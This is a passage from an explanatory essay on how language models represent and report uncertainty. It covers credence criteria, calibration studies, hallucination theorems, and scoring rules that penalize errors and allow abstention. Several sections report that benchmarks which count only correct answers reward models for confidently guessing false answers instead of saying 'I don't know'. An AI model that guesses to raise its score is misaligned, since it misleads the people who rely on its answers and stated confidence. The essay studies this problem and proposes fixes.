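- Coherence: its values for related claims should fit together as logic and probability require.
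- Uniformity: the model should represent belief in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces output.

Neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to show that a representation is what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many internal structures to be roughly coherent. For example, a model might represent what a particular encyclopedia says, and that representation could be coherent and mostly accurate without being what the model believes. To rule it out, we'd have to find out whether the model relies on it when answering.

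Uniformity is useful in practice because researchers can check a representation only on claims whose truth they know, but they want to apply it to claims whose truth they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect real models to fall in the middle. They also acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation.

### Credences and shares of sampled answers

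Matta and colleagues define a credence and a generation distribution separately. For a question $x$ and a candidate answer $y$,

$$c(x,y) = P(y \text{ is the right answer to } x),$$
$$g(x,y) = P(\text{the model produces } y \text{ when asked } x).$$

The first probability is the one an ideally coherent believer would assign. Sampling faithfulness means that $g = c$ for every question and answer.

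Keeling and Street's discussion of sampling shows how much this assumes. Users can set a temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the word probabilities before sampling. Suppose A and B are one-word answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. Then A's probability is 0.98 at temperature 0.1, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.55 at 2. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, so at most one of these probabilities can equal the model's credence in A.

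Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 is the least arbitrary choice, because developers typically use it in training. But even at that temperature, they know of no mechanism that would make the frequency of each answer match the model's credence in it. Matta and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which exaggerates the lead of the most common answer.

### Testing the estimates for coherence

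Matta and colleagues compared three confidence estimates using a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters (weights) and 1,500 short factual questions, each asked sixteen times. They measured discrimination, calibration and coherence. The calibration error in the table resembles the ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root of the average.

| Estimate | Calibration error | AUROC | Gap from product rule |
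|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.778 | 0.559 | 0.060 |
| True-or-false readout | 0.700 | 0.596 | 0.268 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.251 | 0.825 | 0.257 |

The last column comes from a different set of questions, which take two steps to answer, like "In what year was the director of *Fight Club* born?" If a model has a credence of 0.8 that the director is Fincher, and of 0.7 in a birth year given that it's Fincher, the product rule implies a credence of 0.56 in both answers together. The column shows the average gap between the confidence measured for the full question and the product for its two steps.

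The stated probabilities have the smallest gap, but only because they were nearly always close to 1, and the product of two numbers close to 1 is also close to 1. Another test showed that they were incoherent. The model's probabilities for its different answers to one question should add up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average. A model could be off by that much if it gave seven different answers to a question across runs and rated each at 0.9.

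The two-step questions also test logical entailment. Once we tell a model that Fincher directed the film, it only has to find his birth year, so its confidence should be at least as high as it was for the full question. Instead, confidence, measured by agreement among samples, fell on 31% of questions. For five other models, tested on fewer questions, it fell on 14% to 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points.

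### What a violation refutes

A violation shows that the model's beliefs are incoherent, the measurement doesn't reflect them faithfully, or both. Suppose fifteen of sixteen answers agree on the full question and eleven of sixteen agree on the easier one, giving estimates of 0.94 and 0.69. The model may really be more confident about the full question. Or it may have coherent credences of 0.7 for the full question and 0.8 for the easier one, but give answers in shares that don't match them. The samples look the same in both cases.

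Matta and colleagues say that the estimates can't be used for anything that needs coherent probabilities, whether the fault lies in the model's beliefs or in the measurement. That seems right. They suggest rewording the questions to tell the two faults apart. If an estimate stays the same under rewording but still breaks the rules of probability, the fault is probably in the model's beliefs. However, agreement among samples changed by an average of 0.163 between two wordings of the same question. Since the measurement failed this check, the experiment doesn't support their description of the violations as failures of the model.

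Some violations could also be due to chance, because with only sixteen samples a true share of 0.7 can easily come out as 0.6 or 0.8. Matta and colleagues found that the differences between wordings grew when they increased the number of samples from four to sixteen. This is evidence that noise doesn't explain those differences, but we can't tell from it how much of the 31% is noise.

A coherent model can also fail the entailment test by being wrong about the first step. Suppose a model is certain that Ridley Scott directed *Fight Club* and that he was born in 1937. Asked when the film's director was born, it will answer "1937" every time. If we then tell it that the director was Fincher, it may be unsure when Fincher was born, so its confidence falls on a question that was supposed to be easier. This is coherent, because we corrected one of its beliefs between the two measurements. The rule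 applies only if the model already accepted the answer we supplied.

### Inside a stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) investigated how models produce inflated confidence numbers, mainly in two small models, a Qwen and a Llama with about 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 99.

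The researchers replaced wrong answers with correct ones, as if the model had given them, and selected the cases in which this sharply lowered the model's confidence. They then looked for the parts of the network responsible by measuring the model's preference for high numbers over low ones.

A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect. When the researchers removed the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, the preference for high numbers fell by 74% to 79%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be, because they changed the network and observed the result.

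A control experiment on the Qwen model tested whether the components respond to correctness. One question asked for a man's occupation, and the model had wrongly answered "architect". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement.

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Same answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
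| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer | board game | −8.68 |

The preference fell by a similar amount each time. In these cases, the model was confident because the answer was its own, and whether the replacement was right made little difference. Only about three of the ten most important components were the same as those involved in retrieving the facts.

But the researchers had selected cases where the correct answer lowered confidence. The same search on cases where it raised confidence found ten entirely different leading components. So other parts of the network may respond to correctness at least sometimes.

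Reducing the influence of the ten leading components made the stated numbers better calibrated. On the PopQA question set, the Qwen model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.492 to 0.111. This improvement doesn't establish that the intervention removed a bias and revealed the model's real credence, because a simple statistical correction can also produce a low ECE. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated numbers into probabilities, using answers already marked right or wrong. It reduced the Llama model's ECE on PopQA from 0.568 to 0.008 without changing the network, while the best internal intervention reduced the ECE to 0.018.

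Zhao and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy for stated confidence, not for uncertainty about the facts. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the components do well on use, because changing them changes the output. They also recur across sets of questions, which counts towards uniformity, but they do badly on accuracy.

### Predicting success from activations

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as running commands and reading the results. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to predict whether agents would complete tasks in Bash (a command-line language), SQL (a database language) and Python. They tested three coding models, with up to ten turns per task.

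Their simplest predictor used the average probability of the words the agent produced, adjusted for calibration. A second used patterns in those probabilities over the whole attempt. For a third, the researchers averaged the agent's activations at the points where it chose its actions, compressed them to 64 numbers and trained a probe on known successes and failures. They tested every predictor on tasks that they had kept out of its training. For the largest model, the AUROCs were:

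| Predictor | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 0.627 | 0.624 | 0.555 |
| Patterns in word probabilities | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.655 |
| Activations at each action | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.711 |

Across the three models and three kinds of task, a predictor using activations had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations. (In one of them the best was a different method, which tracked how the activations changed during the attempt.)

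These results show that activations contain information about success that the output-based predictors miss. But for the largest model, the second predictor, which uses only word probabilities, closes more than half of the gap between the first and the third. Part of the third predictor's advantage may therefore come from having more data.

The results don't show that the agents have credences about their own success. A probe might only be detecting a type of task that agents usually fail. To find out whether an agent uses the information the probe detects, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the agent behaves differently, for example by checking its work more often. Mammen and colleagues also trained their probes separately for each model and kind of task, so they didn't test for uniformity.

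Probes and samples can also give different measures of a model's coherence. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes on twelve models to estimate the probabilities that a statement was true, false or neither. The statements were about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, and some had the form "Given $x$, $P$". The estimates were rarely exactly coherent, but the median adjustment needed to make them coherent was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject.

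This result is hard to compare directly with Matta and colleagues' because the two studies tested different models and rules. The probes were also trained on logically consistent labels, which may account for some of the probes' coherence. Even so, the probe result is another reason not to infer incoherent beliefs from incoherent samples.

Dies and colleagues also separate the strength of a belief from its stability. A model could be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable. They measured a belief's stability by pairing it with each of the other statements that the model didn't reject and counting how often the belief survived.

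The probability of a belief explained only 39% to 47% of the variation in its stability. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the models in conversation, less stable beliefs shifted more than stable beliefs of equal probability in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. This complicates Hofweber and colleagues' idea that a stronger belief is one that's harder to give up, because no single number measures both probability and stability.

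### Several candidates for the internal credence

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.95 in A. Fourteen of its sixteen sampled answers are A, a frequency of 0.875. A readout gives 0.7 and a probe gives 0.55. A developer who wants to reward faithful uncertainty has to choose which of the last three numbers to compare with the stated 0.95.

| Internal signal | Value | Squared penalty for stating 0.95 |
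|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.875 | 0.006 |
| Readout | 0.70 | 0.063 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.160 |

Rewarding the model for matching the level of agreement among its samples would barely change its stated confidence, while rewarding it for matching the probe would lower that confidence to 0.55. Both rewards would be intended to make the model report its "internal credence".

A reward that narrows the generation distribution would also make the samples agree more often, even if the model had learned nothing new about the treaty.

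If the developer only wants to decide which answers to send to an expert, they can handle these disagreements by comparing each signal with actual outcomes and using whichever best separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not it's a credence. Honesty is harder to reward, because there is no accepted test for what the model believes. If it states 0.875, that number matches its samples but not the probe, and either or neither could be its belief.

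## Next-word training, which scores the whole distribution

A developer can score a model's generation distribution without settling what the model believes. Next-word training does so at every position in a text, using the logarithmic score. Suppose a share $q_i$ of texts continue with answer $i$, and the model gives that answer a probability of $p_i$. The average penalty is

$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i + \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

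The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is zero when the model's probabilities equal the shares, and positive otherwise. So if 60% of texts give A as the year of the treaty and 40% give B, the model minimises its penalty only by giving A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4.

The same is true of longer stretches of text. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. For example, if the year A takes two tokens, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.8, the penalties are 0.288 and 0.223, which add up to 0.511, or −ln 0.6.

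Other strictly proper scores have the same optimum but are hard to compute for whole texts. The Brier score includes the squared probability of every possible outcome, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of twenty tokens. The logarithmic score needs only the probability of the text that occurred. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) write in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that it is essentially the only proper score with this property. They avoided this problem by applying the Brier score to one token at a time, and report that this could improve the text their models produced.

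### What the probabilities are calibrated to

Log loss calibrates a model to what people write. If nine out of ten websites have copied a misprint, A, the best prediction for the next website gives A a probability of 0.9, even though A is false.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has some evidence of this. Before any further training, GPT-4 did only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. It improved a lot after reinforcement learning from human feedback, although OpenAI hadn't checked whether that training data included TruthfulQA questions.

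If the texts are accurate, log loss can also calibrate a model to the facts. Suppose every text gives the right year, but the model hasn't memorised this treaty's year and has only indirect clues. If the year that such clues point to is right 60% of the time, the model minimises its average penalty by giving that year a probability of 0.6.

### Sampling an answer or choosing the best one

A different distribution maximises a correctness-only reward. When A is right in 60% of cases, this reward is highest if the model always answers A. The table compares the log loss with the share of answers that are right, which equals the average correctness-only reward.

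| Probability of answering A | Average log loss | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 52% |
| 0.80 | 0.778 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 1.229 | 59% |
| 1.00 | infinite | 60% |

Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6, and answers sampled at that probability are right 52% of the time. If A were right in only 51% of cases, the reward for correctness alone would rise more slowly with the probability of A but would still be highest when that probability is 1.

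We could also get 60% accuracy without changing the model, by taking its most probable answer instead of sampling. The model's probability of 0.6 would still be available to show how uncertain that answer was. Training on correctness reaches the same accuracy by changing the probabilities, so in the extreme case we can no longer distinguish a question where the top answer started at 0.51 from one where it started at 0.99.

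### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

Two graphs in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* became the standard illustration of this effect. OpenAI used a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and read off the model's probability for each option letter. It grouped these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The points lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration before reinforcement learning, and much further from it afterwards.

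OpenAI's graphs plot GPT-4's readouts, which measure how likely the model was to produce each letter. They don't show that GPT-4 became overconfident when people asked how sure it was. The probability that a model says "yes" can differ from the probability it gives to "yes" being right. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that the answer is yes, and it has to reply with one word. Its best policy is to say "yes" every time. A graph of readouts would then show a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.8, even though the credence hadn't changed.

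So the second graph is what we'd expect if reinforcement learning taught GPT-4 to choose the most likely option. We can't tell from the graph whether GPT-4 still had a calibrated internal estimate. Either way, the letter probabilities became less useful to anyone deciding which answers to check.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* suggests that the information can survive training with human feedback. A model trained this way looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. This is what would happen if training had multiplied the log-odds of each answer by 2.5. A probability of 0.6 would have become 0.73, and 0.8 would have become 0.97, and a temperature of 2.5 would restore both. The paper warns that more intensive training might do damage that no temperature could repair. For example, if training pushed every probability to 0 or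 1, rescaling could not recover the original values.

### What later experiments found

Option letters are a simple case because each answer is a single token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied answers that a model can word in many ways. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group's share of the 50 answers as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was right.

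The researchers ran more than 650 tests on mathematics and trivia questions, using models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, which have had only next-word training, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Small models did about as well as large ones. Many models with further training were miscalibrated, usually from overconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to the log loss. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on certain questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Making that answer slightly less probable on those questions would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They then assume, with partial proofs and experimental support, that training finds these adjustments when the adjustments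 are easy to learn.

Keeling and Street knew of no mechanism that would make the frequencies of sampled answers match a model's credences. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a mechanism that makes those frequencies match the model's accuracy, which is enough for calibration but doesn't show that the frequencies are credences.

The mechanism also requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. On a hard mathematics problem, a model that reasons step by step usually can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. Base models that reasoned first were badly calibrated on mathematics, as predicted, but on school-level problems they were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right even when many samples disagreed with it. Matta and colleagues' finding that agreement among samples was poorly calibrated also came from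 a reasoning model, so it doesn't contradict the findings for base models.

The evidence is mixed on which stage of later training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on example instructions caused most of the harm to calibration and that reinforcement learning afterwards added little.

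These results are compatible if calibration depends on the training examples as well as the score. Log loss calibrates a model to its training text, and answers in a synthetic instruction dataset may be distributed very differently from answers to exam questions. The 2023 experiments support this, since fine-tuning did more harm when the synthetic examples were badly distributed.

The damage can go beyond the size of the probabilities. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the wording of a question than the base version, which was already well calibrated on individual wordings. However, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) improved the calibration of DPO-trained models both by adjusting the temperature and by further fine-tuning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the problem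 persists mainly because developers optimise what they measure and generally don't measure calibration.

### Why a good predictor makes false statements

Matching the distribution of text can lead a model to generate false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must produce some plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if its training text contains none. One example in the paper is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but if a program makes up posts like this one, most of them will be false.

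Suppose the training text consists of a million posts about lunches, each stating one fact, and 200,000 of these facts appear exactly once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of posts whose facts appear only once to estimate the share of future posts that will state facts missing from the training text, which here is about 20%.

A model that matches the text therefore has to put about 20% of its probability on statements that weren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of the 20% goes to false statements.

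For training sets of $n$ documents, Kalai and Vempala show that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge M - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $M$ is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by $n$. If the miscalibration is 0.03 and there are 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact, the lower limit in the lunch example is 0.2 − 0.03 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.16.

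"Miscalibration" here means a mismatch between how often the model generates statements and how often they occur in text. We group statements that the model generates with similar probability and check whether their average frequency in text matches that probability. This is a weak requirement, because a model that generates every possible statement equally often meets it even though nearly all of its statements are false.

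The proof assumes a simplified world where documents are independent, contain at most one relevant fact each and never state falsehoods. The facts don't change, and the model generates text without a prompt. The most important assumption is that nothing in the training text makes some unseen statements much more likely than others. This fails if, for example, people eat predictable lunches, because a model can then learn their habits and make fewer errors.

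A weaker version of this last assumption requires only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, without requiring them to be equally common in text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that with this version, the bound depends on the size of the training set and gives no information once that set is large enough.

The theorem gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn, or in references to well-known books, which appear many times. Models do invent references, so there must be other causes, such as limited capacity to store facts. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship experimentally and found that its strength varied considerably with the model and the data. The theorem therefore explains one source of error better than it predicts a particular model's error rate.

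### From rare facts to other errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the argument by comparing generation with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements to be judged are valid ones, sampled as they occur in text, and half are errors, sampled evenly from all $E$ possible errors. To turn a language model into a judge, we accept a statement if the model's probability of generating it is above $1/E$. If $V$ is the number of valid statements, then

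$$\text{generation error} \ge 2 \times \text{judging error} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta.$$

If the judge accepts an error, the model must generate that error with a probability above $1/E$, which adds directly to the generation error. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up 20% of text, a calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on statements below that threshold. Valid statements can account for at most $V/E$ of this, so the rest goes to errors.

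The term $\delta$ is the difference between the share of ordinary text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Log loss keeps this difference small because, if it weren't zero, we could lower the loss by multiplying the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by one number and then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

This version also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and reliably counted one, which suggests DeepSeek-V3 was poorly suited to the task.

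### What happens when a model may abstain

Kalai and Vempala's original theorem had no questions and no "I don't know" replies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds both. Suppose each question has one correct answer chosen at random, as with birthdays, and the training text contains $N$ examples, some of which are abstentions. If $s$ is the share of examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, then with at least 99% probability

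$$\text{error} \ge s - \frac{2}{\text{wrong answers per question}} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers. If $s$ is 0.2 and the text has 100 million examples, the error rate is at least $0.18 - \delta$. With a million examples, this lower bound falls to about $0.08 - \delta$.

Abstentions in the training text don't solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns to abstain where writers do. An obituary writer knows the person's birthday and states it, even if the model has never seen it anywhere else.

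But the theorem allows for language models that make no errors. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and abstains on everything else. These models avoid errors by departing from the distribution of text, which makes $\delta$ large. The paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and attributes their persistence after further training largely to benchmarks that reward guessing.

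A model can depart from the distribution of text without having worse credences. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and has a credence of 1/365 in each date. It will be wrong 364 times out of 365 if it samples a date, but never if it says "I don't know". Its credences are equally well calibrated in both cases.

Kalai and Vempala present GPT-4's graphs as an example of later training reducing hallucinations but worsening calibration, though they note that the graphs measure a different kind of calibration. The graphs are weak evidence for this trade-off because GPT-4 was choosing among four letters, and always choosing the most likely letter would make calibration look worse on the graph even if training hadn't prevented any hallucinations.

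### Scoring a distribution that includes "I don't know"

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a way to evaluate a model's probabilities for every option in a multiple-choice question, with "I don't know" as an extra option. The Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

$$\text{DCS} = (l_c\,p_c - l_w P_W)(1 - p_{\text{idk}}),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct option, $P_W$ is the total probability of the wrong options and $p_{\text{idk}}$ is the probability of "I don't know". The weights $l_c$ and $l_w$ are normally 1, so scores run from −1 to 1 and complete abstention scores 0.

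Burns compares two models that both give the correct option a probability of 0.40. One puts 0.59 on wrong options and 0.01 on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.188. The other puts 0.21 on wrong options and 0.39 on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.116. A score based only on the probability of the correct option would be the same for both.

Although the DCS uses the whole distribution, it doesn't reward a model for giving an honest one. In the treaty example, answering A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 has an expected score of 0.04, while always answering A has an expected score of 0.2. If the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right, the model scores best by always abstaining. A model trained on the DCS would therefore learn to put all its probability on one answer or on abstaining.

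Burns deliberately chose a score that isn't proper, on the grounds that questions have fixed answers and it makes no sense to ask for frequencies. This reason is weak, because calibration compares confidence with accuracy over many questions, each of which can have a fixed answer. A better defence is that the DCS evaluates a policy for answering. Users can move the threshold for answering to $l_w/(l_c + l_w)$, so making $l_w$ three times $l_c$ requires a 75% chance of being right. (Burns's formal definition doesn't allow $l_w$ to exceed $l_c$, but the paper's own examples ignore this restriction.)

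Burns tested six models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. On six of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score was 0.19, for a Llama model on MMLU, where its accuracy was 0.678. Burns takes the results as a sign of overconfidence, but part of the gap between score and accuracy comes from the scale. At the same accuracy, the Llama model would have scored only 0.356 even if it had put all its probability on its chosen options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores −0.5, even though it may be honestly expressing ignorance.

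### Writing out several answers

The DCS is an evaluation measure, whereas *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to shape the sampled distribution directly. Correct answers get a higher reward if they agree in meaning with other samples for the same question, and incorrect answers get a higher reward if they disagree. This is meant to make agreement a sign of correctness, so a model trained this way wouldn't necessarily keep the 0.6/0.4 split that log loss favours.

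A model can also write the distribution in a single response. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to give three different answers, each with a confidence. Given a patient's symptoms, for example, it might write tuberculosis at 0.4, pneumonia at 0.3 and bronchitis at 0.3. The model earns a point for each correct answer, minus the average Brier penalty on its three confidences. This extends Damani and colleagues' reward for a single answer.

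The researchers tested the method on medical diagnosis, general questions with some of the evidence removed, and short programming tasks. The table compares models trained with a Brier term, some to write one answer and others to write three. For those that write three, the figures are for the first answer.

| Task | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, three answers | ECE, one answer | ECE, three answers |
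|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Missing evidence | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

On diagnosis, where several conditions can count as correct, the three-answer model found more of them in total, but its first answer was less accurate. The three-answer model trained without the Brier term also gave more varied answers. Its thirty answers per question included about eight different ones on average, compared with four from repeated sampling of a single-answer model.

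Calibration got worse on the questions with missing evidence because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been much lower. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, stating one third for each gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.144 per answer, while stating 0.1 gives 0.09. The reward therefore favoured lower confidences, but the researchers found that the model didn't explore enough during training to stop making them add up to 1. With log loss, training can adjust the probability of an answer that the model never samples, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a lower confidence only after the model has written one.

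## Scoring the answer, with a penalty for errors and none for abstaining

A developer can ignore a model's probabilities and score only whether it answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, already do this, but they give both errors and abstentions zero. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this scoring helps explain why models still make confident false statements. They propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question.

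### Why counting right answers rewards guessing

If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". Even if the treaty were equally likely to date from any of a hundred years, naming one of them would have an expected score of 0.01, compared with 0 for abstaining. This holds whatever the model believes, as long as one of the answers it could give must be right.

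*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint of the same work, illustrates this with two hypothetical models that have the same knowledge. The first abstains when it is unsure, and the second always guesses. The second correctly answers every question the first does, plus a few by luck, so it ranks higher.

Kalai and colleagues found a real pair like this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

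| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. The higher accuracy doesn't seem to reflect greater knowledge, because when the researchers instructed both models to guess whenever they were unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

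The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks from four public leaderboards to see how common this kind of grading is. Only WildBench, in which a grader model scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. But "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. The survey covers headline scores, and less prominent tests can differ. For example, the correct answer to one question in a social bias test, which describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, is that we can't know.

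One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports a calibration error. Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a measure of hallucination, because a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Readers who notice the 0% know not to trust the answer, but those who ignore it would be better served if the model abstained.

The survey shows what benchmarks reward. Kalai and colleagues reason that these rewards shape models because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and finished models. This is plausible, but they don't measure how large the effect is.

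### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer scores $1-t$, a wrong one scores $-t$ and an abstention scores 0, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. If the model has a credence of $c$ in its best answer, the expected score for giving it is

$$c(1-t) - (1-c)t = c - t,$$

so answering pays when $c$ is greater than $t$. With a credence of 0.6 in A, the model should answer at $t = 0.5$, where it expects 0.1, and abstain at $t = 0.75$, where answering would cost it 0.15 on average. At $t = 0$ errors are free, and we're back to counting right answers.

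C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input. The rule has several forms that all lead to the same decisions. Adding $t$ to every score turns the penalty into a reward for abstaining. Dividing the original scores by $1-t$ instead makes a right answer worth 1. The table shows the three forms at $t = 0.75$.

| Form | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
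| Scores above | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |

We use the model's credence to calculate what the model should do, but the grader doesn't need it, because a program can compute the score from the reply and an answer key. The main attraction of scoring only the model's acts is that the developer doesn't have to decide whether a readout, a probe or a count of samples is the model's real credence.

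A model still needs something like a credence to do well. Its average score is the share of questions it answers, multiplied by the difference between its accuracy on those questions and $t$. Of the two calibrated models that illustrated discrimination, one has 0.6 confidence in every answer, and the other has 0.9 in half its answers and 0.3 in the rest. They would score as follows.

| Model | Average score at $t = 0.5$ | Average score at $t = 0.75$ |
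|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.9 for half, 0.3 for half | 0.20 | 0.075 |

The second model does better at both thresholds because it can pick out the answers that are likely to be right. It doesn't need a credence in the philosopher's sense to do this. A model could also earn a good score if it had learned to answer questions about capitals and decline questions about treaties, without assessing any particular answer.

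The score also gives little information about how confident the model is. If it answers at $t = 0.5$, its credence could be 0.51 or 0.99, and the reward is the same for both. If it then abstains at $t = 0.75$, we can infer that its credence lies between 0.5 and 0.75, provided that it follows the rule. (Averaging over all possible thresholds leads back to scoring rules for probabilities.)

### Stating the penalty in the question

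A model can't apply a threshold it hasn't been given. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, test questions that include the scoring rule. For example, a question might come with a note that wrong answers lose a point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. With no penalty for errors, the note would be that the model should give its best guess. Human exams often state their scoring rules too, and students guess more when there's no penalty.

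The researchers want to add these notes to benchmarks that developers already use, because specialised hallucination tests attract little attention. A test with several thresholds would also check whether a model can adjust to the stakes.

They tried the idea on four leading models in February 2026. They also tested a simple way of reducing errors, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent and abstains if they aren't. The next table gives results on SimpleQA when the question didn't mention scoring. (The shares of wrong answers and abstentions follow from the published scores, and rounding may put them off by a point.)

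| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out.

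These four models are no longer the newest, and the figures for a later one, GPT-5.5, are second-hand. The website Live in the Future reports that it answered 57% of questions correctly on the AA-Omniscience benchmark and had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate can only refer to the questions it didn't get right, which would mean that it gave wrong answers to a little under 40% of all questions and abstained on very few.

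When Kalai and colleagues deducted a point for each error, the average scores on SimpleQA were as follows.

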